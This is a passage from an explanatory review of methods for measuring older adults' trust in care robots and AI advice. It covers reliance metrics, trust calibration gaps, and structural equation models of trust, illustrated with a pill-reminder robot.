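Gul and colleagues warn that older adults' self-reports vary in accuracy, and that limited cognition can affect how well someone judges a situation. For example, a man with memory loss may sincerely rate his trust in the robot six out of seven on Friday because he has forgotten its mistake on Thursday. Gul and colleagues recommend combining several methods.

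Shorter questionnaires make the task easier. Malle and Ullman have had good results with a ten-item form, which they suggest for tracking trust over time. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a three-item version of an older trust scale responds to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicts whether people intend to rely on it. The carer should avoid shortening or rewording a questionnaire herself, even if a tired patient finds a word like "meticulous" hard. Altering a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validation, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examined how researchers use another popular trust scale.

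A sensible alternative is to give up on a comparable score and ask him one plain question about one task. The question should be read aloud straight after the reminder, with two or three possible answers. If he is asked again an hour later and his answer has changed though nothing has happened in between, it is too unstable to use. His daughter should not answer for him, because she would be reporting her own trust in the robot.

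Observing people helps to measure their trust when asking them about it doesn't work. In one of the home studies that Gul and colleagues reviewed, a robot guided people with dementia through making a cup of tea. The researchers scored trust by coding what the ten participants did and what they said in an interview. This method needs a trained observer and a clear rule for what counts as trusting behaviour. The rule has to distinguish between people who stop because they have lost track of the task and people who stop because they doubt the robot.

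### Watching what the person does

The most common behavioural measure is compliance, or whether the person does what the robot says. In one study in the same review, people played a timed escape game with the humanoid robot Pepper. Following its instructions counted as trust, and ignoring them counted as a lack of trust. By that rule, the man who took his tablet on the Sunday evening when nobody answered the phone would count as trusting the robot, even though he did not trust it.

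Checking behaviour provides some information about trust that compliance does not. The daughter can note whether her father looks in the pillbox or rings her before he acts. Similarly, Ding and colleagues recorded whether people accepted a chatbot's reply, rejected it or asked a further question. A lack of checking is harder to interpret, because he may trust the robot or may have forgotten that he could look. The key measure is whether he checks more where the robot is weaker, for example in the week after a new prescription.

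People with good memories can report these habits themselves. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a scale, tested on more than 2,000 sets of answers, that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of AI during problem solving. Respondents have to remember what they did, so the scale would suit the daughter better than her father.

Gul and colleagues propose a framework that combines these observations and questionnaires with heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and brain activity. Ding and colleagues object that heart rate reflects stress and not necessarily trust. Heart rate would be even harder to interpret in a patient with a heart condition or a fever.

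Questionnaires given before and after an encounter also miss what happens in between. Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, estimate trust continuously with a model in which each experience moves it part of the way towards the quality of that experience:

new trust = old trust + γ × (latest experience − old trust)

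The model's constant γ sets how fast trust changes. Over four sessions with a small humanoid robot, participants' questionnaire scores predicted the model's estimates, which they had not done with an earlier version of the model. The model is less useful for checking calibration, because it calculates experience partly from the robot's performance. Comparing its estimate with that performance would therefore be partly circular.

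### What a compliance rate hides

Suppose the daughter has records of 200 reminders, collected over 50 days at four a day. The robot was right 190 times. The other ten times, the sensor missed an opened compartment, so the robot told her father to take a tablet he had already swallowed.

| | He followed it | He did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reminders | 186 | 4 | 190 |
| Wrong reminders | 8 | 2 | 10 |
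| Total | 194 | 6 | 200 |

He complied with 194 of 200 reminders, or 97%, and the robot was right 95% of the time. The two figures look well matched. The rows of the table give a different picture:

- He ignored 4 of 190 right reminders, so his rate of under-reliance was 4/190 = 2.1%.
- He followed 8 of 10 wrong reminders, so his rate of over-reliance was 8/10 = 80%.

Overall compliance obscures the second figure because only one in twenty reminders was wrong. If he had resisted all ten wrong reminders, his compliance would have been 186/200 = 93%. If he had followed all ten, it would have been 98%. His response to the wrong reminders, which is what matters for his safety, can therefore change overall compliance by only five percentage points. Also, 93% and 97% are equally far from the robot's 95% accuracy, so a comparison of overall levels would rate a man who caught every error no better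 than one who took eight double doses.

Someone could even match the robot's 95% accuracy by ignoring one reminder in 20 at random, but he would still follow nine or ten of the ten wrong ones. A report on his reliance therefore needs to include both how often he follows the robot and how well he distinguishes its right reminders from its wrong ones.

The 80% is uncertain because it is based on ten cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The fewer mistakes a robot makes, the longer it takes to learn how users respond to them. Researchers can speed this up by planting errors, but nobody should do that with a real heart medicine.

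### Comparing decisions before and after advice

The table still doesn't show how much the robot influenced him, because on many evenings he would have taken the tablet anyway. To tell when advice changes a decision, researchers ask people to decide alone, then show them the machine's advice and let them revise. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) calls this the judge-advisor paradigm. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used such a process with two or more steps.

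In the kitchen, someone would ask the man just before each reminder whether he thinks he has already taken the tablet. The 200 reminders might then divide as follows:

| Reminder | His own belief beforehand | What he does | Times | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Not taken yet | Takes it | 150 | None, since he agreed already |
| Right | Already taken | Takes it | 36 | Correct reliance on the robot |
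| Right | Already taken | Leaves it | 4 | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Already taken | Takes another | 3 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Already taken | Leaves it | 2 | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Not taken yet | Takes another | 5 | None, since he agreed already |

The classification follows *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision and the advice agree. That leaves only 45 of the 200 reminders. Two measures summarise them, using formulas set out in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

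- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first accepts correct advice. Here it is 36/(36 + 4) = 90%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was right at first resists wrong advice. Here it is 2/(2 + 3) = 40%.

So the robot usually corrects his mistakes, and it talks him out of the truth in three cases out of five.

Researchers disagree about how to count the last row of the table. An older approach, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls the traditional view, counts anyone who acts on wrong advice as over-relying, which gives eight cases out of ten. The newer measures leave out the five evenings when he and the robot made the same mistake. This is right for a psychologist who wants to isolate the robot's influence, but the daughter also needs the older figure, because a double dose is equally dangerous whether or not the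 robot changed his mind.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that results like these produce a contradiction. The man makes 188 correct decisions with the robot, compared with the 155 he would make by memory alone and the 190 he would make by always obeying it. Because he would do better by always obeying, he appears to rely on the robot too little. Yet eight of his 12 mistakes come from following wrong reminders, which looks like relying on it too much.

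Their solution is to measure the level of reliance separately from the ability to discriminate. They define the level as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the machine:

reliance level = 39/45 = 87%

They then compare this with an ideal decision-maker who has the same clues. If a glance into the evening compartment always showed whether the tablet was still there, the ideal decision-maker would side with the robot in the 40 disagreements where it was right and in no others, a reliance level of 89%. By this standard, the man relies on the robot very slightly too little, even though he follows 80% of its errors.

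The ideal decision-maker gets 195 of the 200 right. The other five are beyond reach, because memory and robot are both wrong and the method only allows a choice between them. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the robot exactly 39 times, as the man did, would get 194. Guo and colleagues divide each shortfall by the most that combining memory and robot could add to the better of the two alone, which is 195 − 190 = 5:

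- reliance loss = (195 − 194)/5 = 0.2
- discrimination loss = (194 − 188)/5 = 1.2

Nearly all of the loss comes from following reminders he should ignore and ignoring a few he should follow. Getting him to look in the compartment would help, but telling him to trust the robot either less or more would hardly make a difference.

These sums count a double dose and a missed dose as equally bad, which they seldom are. The man took eight double doses and missed four doses. If he had always obeyed, he would have taken double doses ten times and missed none. So if a double dose of the medicine is more than twice as harmful as a missed one, he did better than he would have by always obeying, even though he made more mistakes.

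All these measures need an independent record of the truth, a first decision from the user, and enough disagreements to count. Guo and colleagues' method also needs a value for each outcome and an account of the clues available. The first decision is the hardest of these to get from someone with memory loss. Asking the man what he remembers may make him stop and think, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists prompts to think among the ways to improve reliance. The test could therefore make him look more careful than he is on an ordinary evening.

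### A single gap between trust and trustworthiness

Ding and colleagues use a simpler measure that a system can calculate while it is running. They subtract the estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, M, from the estimate of the person's trust, H:

Δ = H − M

The system reports over-trust if Δ is greater than a threshold, τ, and under-trust if Δ is less than −τ. Anything in between counts as well calibrated. Participants used the chatbot for legal, financial or hiring tasks, for which Ding and colleagues set τ at 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 respectively. They chose the smallest value for the tasks they judged riskiest.

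The sign of the gap is useful because over-trust and under-trust need opposite remedies. But the gap compares overall levels, so it has the same weakness as the compliance rate. If the daughter took her father's compliance as H and the robot's accuracy as M, she would get 0.97 − 0.95 = +0.02, and he would count as well calibrated under even the strictest of the three thresholds.

The method requires two scores on a common scale, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established this for their own. An observer decided how much each flaw or correction in the chatbot's replies should change M. H started at a value based on a questionnaire, then changed with participants' ratings and their decisions to accept or reject replies. Their scoring of the questionnaire gave people who worried more about privacy a higher starting level of trust.

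The threshold did not work as intended either. The gap exceeded it on 103 of 144 recorded steps. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold but triggered alarms on the smallest share of steps, because their gaps were smaller. A care manager therefore cannot assume that a fixed τ of 0.06 would mean the same thing for another robot.

Timing can also create a false alarm. The system lowered M as soon as the observer marked a flaw, before the participant had seen the reply. In one session the gap jumped to +0.384, then fell to +0.158 a step later, once the participant had rated the faulty answer. Even when a gap persists, the number alone cannot show whether the person has misjudged the machine or the system's assessment of itself is wrong. Ding and colleagues want future versions to keep the evidence behind each score.

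### Calibration without a measure of performance

Some studies use the word "calibration" without measuring both trust and performance. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 South Korean students and early-career professionals, each about an AI system of their own choice. In this survey, "trust calibration" means people's own judgement that their trust fits the system's performance. It rose with trust (standardised coefficient 0.63), as expected, since few people trust a machine they think they shouldn't. Rehman states that the study did not measure performance and that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration. The man with eight double doses, for example, might also report that his trust in his robot matches its performance.

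In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) try to use trust scores to judge whether people trust a system too much or too little. After watching short videos about police facial recognition or payment by face, 938 people completed a trust questionnaire and then chose a description of their trust. The researchers propose that "I trust it completely" suggests over-trust, and that mostly or completely distrusting a system indicates under-trust. They intend this as a first warning to be interpreted in context, and it is reasonable to ask further when someone trusts any machine completely. But complete trust would be nearly right for the kitchen robot's clock and dangerous for its advice on painkillers. Only 29 of the respondents were 55 or older, so the score ranges are particularly uncertain for older users.

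### Trust and reliance measured as one thing

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue more broadly in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI system's predictions. The chatbot experiment by Ding and colleagues is an example. Its software estimates trust from a participant's choices and ratings, but gives about 85% of the weight to the decision to accept or reject a reply.

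This criticism is fair and not hard to address. The daughter can record what her father does and separately ask him how he feels about the robot. If she combined the two into one score, she could not tell whether he obeys the robot despite doubting it or because he never doubts it. In the first case he may need someone to ring on a Sunday evening, and in the second he needs a way to notice the robot's mistakes.

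Benk and Sokol also object that calibration presupposes a known right answer. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, where someone can list the possible outcomes and establish which advice was correct. But they reject it for open-ended problems, where people may still be working out what they want and the AI system may influence what that is. They raise the same objection to Guo and colleagues' method, which they think works only once somebody has settled what the decision is about.

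How much this objection matters depends on the robot's task. It barely applies to reminders, because the man has either taken his tablet or he hasn't. It applies to some health questions but not others. A pharmacist can say whether ibuprofen is safe for him, but not whether an extra year of treatment is worth the side effects. For companionship, there is often no correct answer. If the robot suggests staying in to chat when he had half thought of visiting a friend, his daughter can't mark the suggestion right or wrong, so she can't calculate an error rate.

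## Building and reading a structural equation model of trust

If the daughter finds that her father trusts the robot's reminders too much, she still has to work out which belief keeps his trust high. He may think the sensor cannot fail, or he may feel that the robot means well without considering the sensor, and she would have to correct each belief differently. To find out how such beliefs relate to trust, researchers often give a questionnaire to a few hundred people and fit a structural equation model to the answers. The model estimates qualities that researchers cannot observe directly, such as perceived ability, and how those qualities relate to each other.

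### From answers to an unobserved quality

Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, asked people how far they agreed that "The robot is very capable of performing its job", along with five similar statements. Nobody can see how able a person thinks the robot is, but someone who thinks highly of it should tend to agree with all six. The measurement model therefore treats each answer as a sign of a hidden belief, which statisticians call a latent variable. For three of the items, it looks like this:

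x₁ = λ₁A + e₁
x₂ = λ₂A + e₂
x₃ = λ₃A + e₃

Here x₁ is a person's answer to the first item and A is how able they believe the robot is. The loading, λ₁ (lambda), is how strongly the answer follows that belief. The error, e₁, covers everything else that affects the answer, such as odd wording or a lapse of attention. The arithmetic is simplest if A and all the items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

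Researchers can work out the loadings without ever seeing A. If the errors are unrelated, two items correlate only because both depend on A, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Suppose items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, items 1 and 3 at 0.48, and items 2 and 3 at 0.42. Then:

λ₁² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

So λ₁ is 0.8, and the other two loadings are 0.7 and 0.6. The squared loading is the share of an item's variation that the belief explains, which is 64% for the first item but only 36% for the third.

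Three items give three correlations and three unknown loadings, so the model reproduces them perfectly and the fit is no evidence that the model is right. Four items give six correlations but only four loadings. This difference of two is the model's degrees of freedom, and it means the model can fail to fit the data.

Most trust models contain several latent variables, such as integrity and benevolence. *A tutorial on evaluating confirmatory factor analysis with lavaan and dynamic* (Boivin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers use theory to decide, before the analysis, which items belong to which variable, and set the other loadings to zero. "I like the robot's values" would then count only towards integrity. If people agree with it mainly because the robot seems kind, the item will correlate with the benevolence items more than the model allows, and the model will fit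 less well.

Researchers also report how consistently people answer the items in each group, usually as Cronbach's α, which rises with the correlations between items and with the number of items. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, recommend an α of at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one. They also distrust values above about 0.95, because the items may be near-copies of each other. In the study by Gallimore and colleagues, α was 0.95 for ability, 0.96 for trust and 0.76 for integrity, so the trust items probably repeat each other. Even an ideal α does not guarantee that the items measure the right thing, since people might answer all six ability items alike because they like the robot.

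### Paths between the qualities

The second part of the model links the latent variables. In a small example, W is how warm a person finds the robot, A is its perceived ability and T is the person's trust:

A = aW + u
T = c′W + bA + v

The coefficient a is the difference in perceived ability that goes with a one-unit difference in warmth. The coefficient b is the difference in trust that goes with a one-unit difference in ability, among people who find the robot equally warm. Similarly, c′ is the difference in trust that goes with warmth among people who think the robot equally able. The terms u and v stand for whatever the model leaves out. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

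T = (c′ + ab)W + (bu + v)

So the total effect of warmth on trust, usually written c, is the direct effect c′ plus the indirect effect ab. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, the indirect effect is 0.30. With ability, benevolence and integrity side by side in the middle, the sum has one product for each:

c = c′ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃

These figures are usually called "effects", which can be misleading. In a survey, they describe how ratings differ between people, but they don't show what would happen if a robot were made warmer, because no one has tested that change.

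### What the fit indices measure

Any set of paths implies a set of correlations between the items. Fit indices summarise how far the implied correlations are from the observed ones.

Suppose 233 people answer 16 items, four each on ability, benevolence, integrity and trust. These items have 120 correlations between them. The model estimates 16 loadings and the six relations between the four qualities, which leaves 98 degrees of freedom. The basic test statistic, χ² (chi-square), would average about 98 if the model were exactly right. Suppose it is 147. A correct model would produce a value that high in only about one in a thousand samples, so the test rejects the model.

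Researchers seldom stop there, because with a large sample the test rejects almost any model. Boivin and colleagues treat a significant result as a reason to look for the fault, not to throw the model away. Two common indices express the size of the misfit instead:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))] = √[49 / (98 × 232)] = 0.046

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀) = 1 − 49/980 = 0.95

In these formulas, df is the degrees of freedom and N is the number of people. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, so low values are good. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a null model in which no items correlate. This example assumes χ²₀ = 1,100 and df₀ = 120 for the null model. High CFI values are good, but the comparison is generous because, as Newsom (2023) points out in a course handout, the null model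 should always fit very badly. Papers often add the Tucker-Lewis index (TLI), which also uses the null model, and the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR), which is roughly the typical gap between a correlation implied by the model and the observed one.

By convention, a model fits well if CFI and TLI are at least 0.95, RMSEA is at most 0.06 and SRMR is at most 0.08. The example meets the cutoffs for both indices calculated above, although the χ² test rejected it. The cutoffs come from a 1999 simulation by Hu and Bentler, which covered only models with three latent variables and 15 items. Groskurth, Bhaktha and Lechner (2025), in *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, warn against using them outside the conditions simulated, because the indices also depend on sample size, the strength of the loadings and the estimation method.

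*What are the weaknesses of the current approaches to evaluate model fit?* notes that RMSEA and SRMR improve as loadings fall, so a model built on poor items can appear to fit better than one built on good items. Suppose a model puts the correlation between benevolence and integrity at 0.5 when it is really 0.8. With loadings of 0.8, the implied correlation between a benevolence item and an integrity item is wrong by 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.19. With loadings of 0.5, it is wrong by only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. The model is equally wrong about the two beliefs in both cases, but lower loadings make the error in the item correlations smaller and so harder to detect.

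A better practice is to simulate cutoffs for each model. Software generates hundreds of data sets from the researchers' model and hundreds more from a version with a known fault, then finds the fit index values that separate the two groups. Boivin and colleagues did this for a 13-item questionnaire completed by 527 students. Their model mostly met the customary cutoffs but failed the tailored ones. According to its 2024 abstract, *Direct discrepancy dynamic fit index cutoffs* extends the method to models with indirect effects.

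Good fit can also be evidence for a part of the model other than the one that interests the reader. In the example, all six relations between the four qualities were free to take any value. Replacing three of them with arrows from ability, benevolence and integrity to trust would leave χ² at exactly 147, with the same 98 degrees of freedom. The fit indices would then be evidence about how the items group together, but not about the arrows.

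### The guard-robot study

Kim, Kim, Lyons and Nam (2020) used structural equation modeling in the study whose "high-vulnerability" label can mislead a care manager. They recruited 233 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them a video of an autonomous guard robot dealing with humans. The model included how human-like and how intelligent viewers thought the robot was. It also included two characteristics of the viewers, their feelings (affect) and their perfect automation schema, which is the belief that machines almost never make errors, combined with harsh judgement when they do. Kim and colleagues assumed that all four factors influence perceived trustworthiness and, through it, trust.

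Gallimore and colleagues describe a video of this type in a related study with 200 viewers. A robot at a checkpoint reads the badges of three men and lets two of them through. The third looks confused and walks back to scan his badge again. The robot gives a final warning, then drives him off with a high-intensity strobe light. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

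The person at risk was therefore in the scene, and Kim and colleagues did not select viewers who were old, ill or dependent. Gallimore and colleagues wanted onlookers because they were studying public opinion, and someone the robot had just confronted might be biased. That choice suited their purpose, but it limits how well the model applies to the man in the kitchen, because the model describes what people think of a robot that could hurt someone else.

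Kim and colleagues found that perceptions of the robot guard and characteristics of the viewer were both related to perceived trustworthiness, which was related to trust. Ability, meaning whether viewers thought the guard could do its job, was the dominant factor. Integrity, or viewers' sense of the guard's principles, was a mediator, an intermediate step between their impressions and perceived trustworthiness.

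Other evidence supports the idea that ability matters, but gives less support to the idea that it matters most. In *On the Role of Beliefs and Trust for the Intention to Use*, Kraus, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed 400 people online about service robots. Trust in a particular robot was predicted by both perceived competence and social influence, which is the belief that people who matter to you think you should use the robot. Social influence mattered more for robots in public places than in private ones. Even so, the man's trust may partly reflect his daughter's enthusiasm for the robot.

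Razin and Feigh pooled the results of many such models as partial correlations, which measure how closely two ratings are related after accounting for the others. Trust had a partial correlation of 0.47 with beliefs about capability, 0.40 with beliefs that the system follows norms or laws, and 0.37 with beliefs that it shares the user's goals. These three beliefs roughly match ability, integrity and benevolence. The correlation for capability is only slightly larger than the other two, and its 95% interval is wide (0.26 to 0.67) because results varied widely across studies. Razin and Feigh conclude that concentrating on capability alone may be a mistake.

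### Expecting a machine to be perfect

Researchers have studied the perfect automation schema in its own right because it predicts that people who hold it will trust a machine highly at first and lose that trust abruptly after an error, which would matter a great deal in care. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* introduced a questionnaire with two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking. For example, someone who expects a pill reminder to be nearly always right would score high on the first part, and someone who would call it useless after a single mistake would score high on the second.

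Studies disagree about which part of the perfect automation schema, high expectations or all-or-none thinking, is related to trust. Gallimore and colleagues cite one study that linked all-or-none thinking to higher trust in automation, and a later set of three that linked high expectations to trust. *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust* (Lyons, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found that each part was related to trust, even after controlling for the other, among 316 people who watched a video of a security robot. Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaire, which Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) have since revised in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*. They define the schema as high initial expectations with little forgiveness after a failure.

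None of these surveys can test the predicted collapse, because that requires ratings before and after an error. In *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a US Air Force report, Alarcon (2021) came closer by giving people a human or robot partner that then let them down. Failures of ability reduced perceived trustworthiness more than failures of benevolence or integrity, and ratings fell more for robots than for humans. Scores on the schema predicted how people's ratings of benevolence changed after the failure. This only partly supports the prediction, since a belief about error-free performance should affect ratings of ability first.

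In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that recent research contradicts earlier evidence for the schema. To resolve the conflict, they designed an online experiment in which people did a simulated X-ray task with help from what was presented as an AI system, an expert or a novice.

If the schema is real, it could work differently in a man with memory loss. The collapse depends on his noticing the error and remembering it. If he forgets each mistake, he might go on expecting perfection indefinitely.

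### Where the association between warmth and trust goes

Kim and colleagues' finding about integrity led to a study that shows how to read an indirect effect. For *The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance*, Fischer, Kim and Hong (2023) recruited 239 people with an average age of 35 on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a picture and a written description of the robot Pepper and gave all their ratings on seven-point scales.

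Fischer and colleagues averaged each person's answers to the items for each quality and ran regressions on the averages. This is not a full structural equation model, because the averages still contain the measurement error that a measurement model would separate out, but the path equations are the same.

They began with perceived trustworthiness as a single quality between warmth and trust. The path from warmth to trustworthiness was 0.55 and the path from trustworthiness to trust was 0.73, so the indirect effect was 0.55 × 0.73 = 0.40. A direct effect of 0.08 made up the total of 0.48. Then they split trustworthiness into its three parts:

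| Path from warmth to trust | Estimate | 95% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through ability | 0.16 | 0.089 to 0.241 | 33% |
| Through benevolence | 0.13 | 0.049 to 0.239 | 27% |
| Through integrity | 0.10 | −0.002 to 0.218 | 21% |
| Direct | 0.09 | Excludes zero | 19% |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.385 to 0.581 | 100% |

c = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.48

If the coefficients are in the units of the scales, as is normally the case with this software, the model predicts that a participant who rated warmth one point higher than another would rate trust about half a point higher. About a third of that difference in trust is associated with the first participant's higher opinion of the robot's ability. People who form a good first impression tend to rate everything more generously, which may explain why warmth and ability ratings are related.

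The intervals come from bootstrapping. The computer draws 5,000 new samples from the original participants, allowing repeats, and calculates the indirect effect in each. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval for integrity just includes zero, so Fischer and colleagues report that integrity did not significantly mediate the relationship.

Integrity may still matter. The interval for its indirect effect runs from just below zero to 0.218, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one as large as the 0.16 estimated for ability. The direct effect needs the same caution. In the first model it was 0.08 and not significant, and the researchers called the mediation full. In the second model it was 0.09 and significant. A reader who looked only at the labels would think these nearly equal estimates contradicted each other.

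Fischer and colleagues then followed Kim and colleagues' suggestion that integrity influences trust only by way of ability and benevolence. They put integrity first in the chain:

- warmth → integrity → ability → trust: 0.59 × 0.54 × 0.50 = 0.16
- warmth → integrity → benevolence → trust: 0.59 × 0.80 × 0.39 = 0.18

Both products were significant, which fits the suggestion. But their final model, which added the intention to use the robot, restored integrity alongside the other two beliefs, and integrity's indirect effect on intention through trust was also significant (0.08). They think all three beliefs may matter more for intention than for trust. Another possible explanation is that the final model fixed the direct effect of first impressions at zero, so the association it had carried had to go through the remaining paths. That could have been enough to move the lower end of integrity's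 interval, previously −0.002, above zero.

The order would matter to a designer. If integrity comes first, a robot that is open about reporting missed doses to the daughter might also seem more competent and kinder to her father. If integrity acts separately from the others, that openness would add to his trust without changing how competent he thinks the robot is. The same 239 sets of answers fit both accounts well.

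### What a survey cannot settle

Better software would not have chosen between these accounts, because different arrows can imply identical correlations. Suppose integrity influences ability and ability influences trust, with no other link. The model then implies:

r(integrity, trust) = r(integrity, ability) × r(ability, trust)

Suppose a robot's perceived principles influence trust only through its perceived ability. If ability's correlations with the other two are 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation between principles and trust must be 0.30. Reversing both arrows, so that people who already trust the robot credit it with ability and then with principles, implies the same 0.30. So does a model in which ability influences both principles and trust. All three models therefore fit the data equally well, whatever the sample size. In most of the published models that Razin and Feigh pooled, perceived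 capability influences trust, but in one, trust influences perceived capability.

Researchers usually choose the direction of each path from theory, since participants answer everything in one sitting. Answering in one sitting also creates correlations between ratings, because some people tick high numbers throughout and others are in a good mood. If one of these influences accounts for 20% of the variation in each of two ratings, the ratings will correlate at 0.20 even if the beliefs are unrelated.

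Similar wording also makes a strong path between two measures less informative. Fischer and colleagues measured ability with items such as "I feel very confident about the robot's skills" and trust with items such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation". Kraus and colleagues make the same criticism of popular models of technology acceptance, since people are unlikely to say they would use something they find useless. They also object to researchers adding or moving variables without a theoretical reason until the model fits.

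Fischer and colleagues measured warmth by asking participants how society views social robots in general, rather than how they themselves viewed Pepper. The path from warmth to trust may therefore partly reflect how people feel about robots as a class.

A path could also reflect a cause that nobody measured. Long experience with gadgets, for example, might make people both see a robot as more capable and trust it more readily. Raising the robot's perceived ability would then increase trust by less than the coefficient suggests. Razin and Feigh state that structural equation models do not prove causality. Good fit makes a causal account more plausible only if the assumptions behind that account hold.

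Some questions can be answered without knowing the causal order. *Astro, I'm Home!*, a study of home robots, tests which features best predict the intention to use social robots, using warmth, competence and the three parts of perceived trustworthiness, among other variables (2026). A manufacturer can use such a prediction to judge who will buy a robot without knowing what causes what. The daughter needs the causal order because she wants to change her father's trust.

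When a structural equation model is fitted to a survey taken once, its coefficients describe differences between people, so they may not show how one person's trust changes when that person's opinion of the robot changes. Researchers have fitted models to older adults too, but surveying a different group once doesn't solve this problem.

### What an experiment adds

An experimenter changes one feature of the robot and randomly assigns people to the versions. Apart from chance differences, mood, answering habits and experience with gadgets are then balanced across the versions, so they cannot explain a difference in average trust. The direction of the effect is also clear, because participants' trust cannot have influenced which version they were assigned.

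In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people each saw one of eight versions of a video of a guard robot at a checkpoint, which varied the robot's reliability and its stated social intent. Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness, so at least some of the association between ability and trust in Kim and colleagues' model is probably causal. Stated intent affected perceived trustworthiness. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, an experiment with 340 people, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) found that viewers trusted a robot more if its intent was described as benevolent rather than self-protective. Intent seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over whether to act on it. A pill reminder that follows a fixed schedule has very little discretion, so a kindly manner might matter less for it.

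Even a good experiment tests only part of a causal chain. Suppose researchers give half their participants a warm-voiced robot, and both perceived ability and trust go up. This shows that the voice affects both, which establishes a and c, but it doesn't show that trust rose because perceived ability rose, since the voice could have raised the two separately. To test b, the researchers would have to change perceived ability by itself, for example by showing some participants a record of the robot's correct reminders. Experiments that vary a robot's warmth or its errors need the same care before researchers draw arrows between the ratings.

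### Checking a published model

A care manager who comes across a diagram full of arrows and coefficients can go through these points before acting on it:

1. Look up who answered and what they experienced. A picture of Pepper and a month with a robot at home are very different bases for a rating.
2. Read the items. If an ability item and a trust item could swap places without anyone noticing, ignore the path between them.
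3. Check α for each group of items. Below 0.7 the items hang together poorly, and above 0.95 they probably repeat each other.
4. Find out whether the researchers fixed the model in advance. If they changed it to improve the fit, it needs testing on new participants.
5. Look for χ² with its degrees of freedom and at least two other fit indices, preferably with cutoffs simulated for that model. Then check whether the paths were free to take any value, in which case the fit is no evidence for them.
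6. See whether the researchers tried other orders of the same variables. If they tried only one, treat the direction of the arrows as an assumption.
7. Read the interval for each indirect effect, not just whether it is significant. Before accepting that one path is stronger than another, look for a test of the difference.
8. Check whether the final outcome is trust, an intention to use the robot or observed reliance.
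9. Find out whether anyone measured the robot's performance. If nobody did, the model may explain why people trust the robot, but it cannot show whether they trust it too much.

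## Which users trust more, and why

Kim et al. and Fischer et al. recruited participants on a website for paid tasks, so their models are not specific to older people or patients. Other researchers have surveyed older adults, mostly to learn who would use a robot or chatbot. They treated trust as one of several reasons someone might use one.

### Where trust sits in models of acceptance

The general models of acceptance come from office software. Davis's technology acceptance model (1989) predicts that people will want to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. UTAUT (2003) kept both ideas, as performance expectancy and effort expectancy, and added social influence (pressure or encouragement from other people) and facilitating conditions (the equipment and help a user needs). Shareef, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Machine Autonomy for Rehabilitation of Elderly People*, object that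 researchers using such models have ignored trust.

Heerink, Kröse, Evers and Wielinga published the Almere model in 2010 to predict whether older people would accept robots and on-screen characters that talk to them. Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026), in *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, list what it added to general acceptance models: anxiety, enjoyment, trust, the robot's apparent social skill, the sense that it is a social partner, and its ability to adapt to the user. In the model, trust and usefulness separately influence the intention to use the robot. A man could therefore think a pill reminder useful but refuse it because he doubted its advice.

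Ham and Maeng's study of domestic humanoid robots, cited by Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues, instead places trust between usefulness and intention. In their model, people who find the robot useful trust it more, and therefore want it. A one-time survey can rarely show which model is right.

Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues asked 217 adults, mostly in the Lisbon area, to rate statements adapted from the Almere questionnaire. Of the 20 statements they kept, "I would trust a robot's advice" had the lowest average, at 2.55 out of 5. The statement that a robot could help with many things averaged 3.59. The researchers also grouped statements whose ratings rose and fell together. Trust and usefulness fell into different groups, as the Almere model would suggest, but trust shared a group with statements that using a robot would be fun and would make a good impression. Most participants had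 never dealt with a care robot, and they may have found it hard to separate trusting one from liking the idea.

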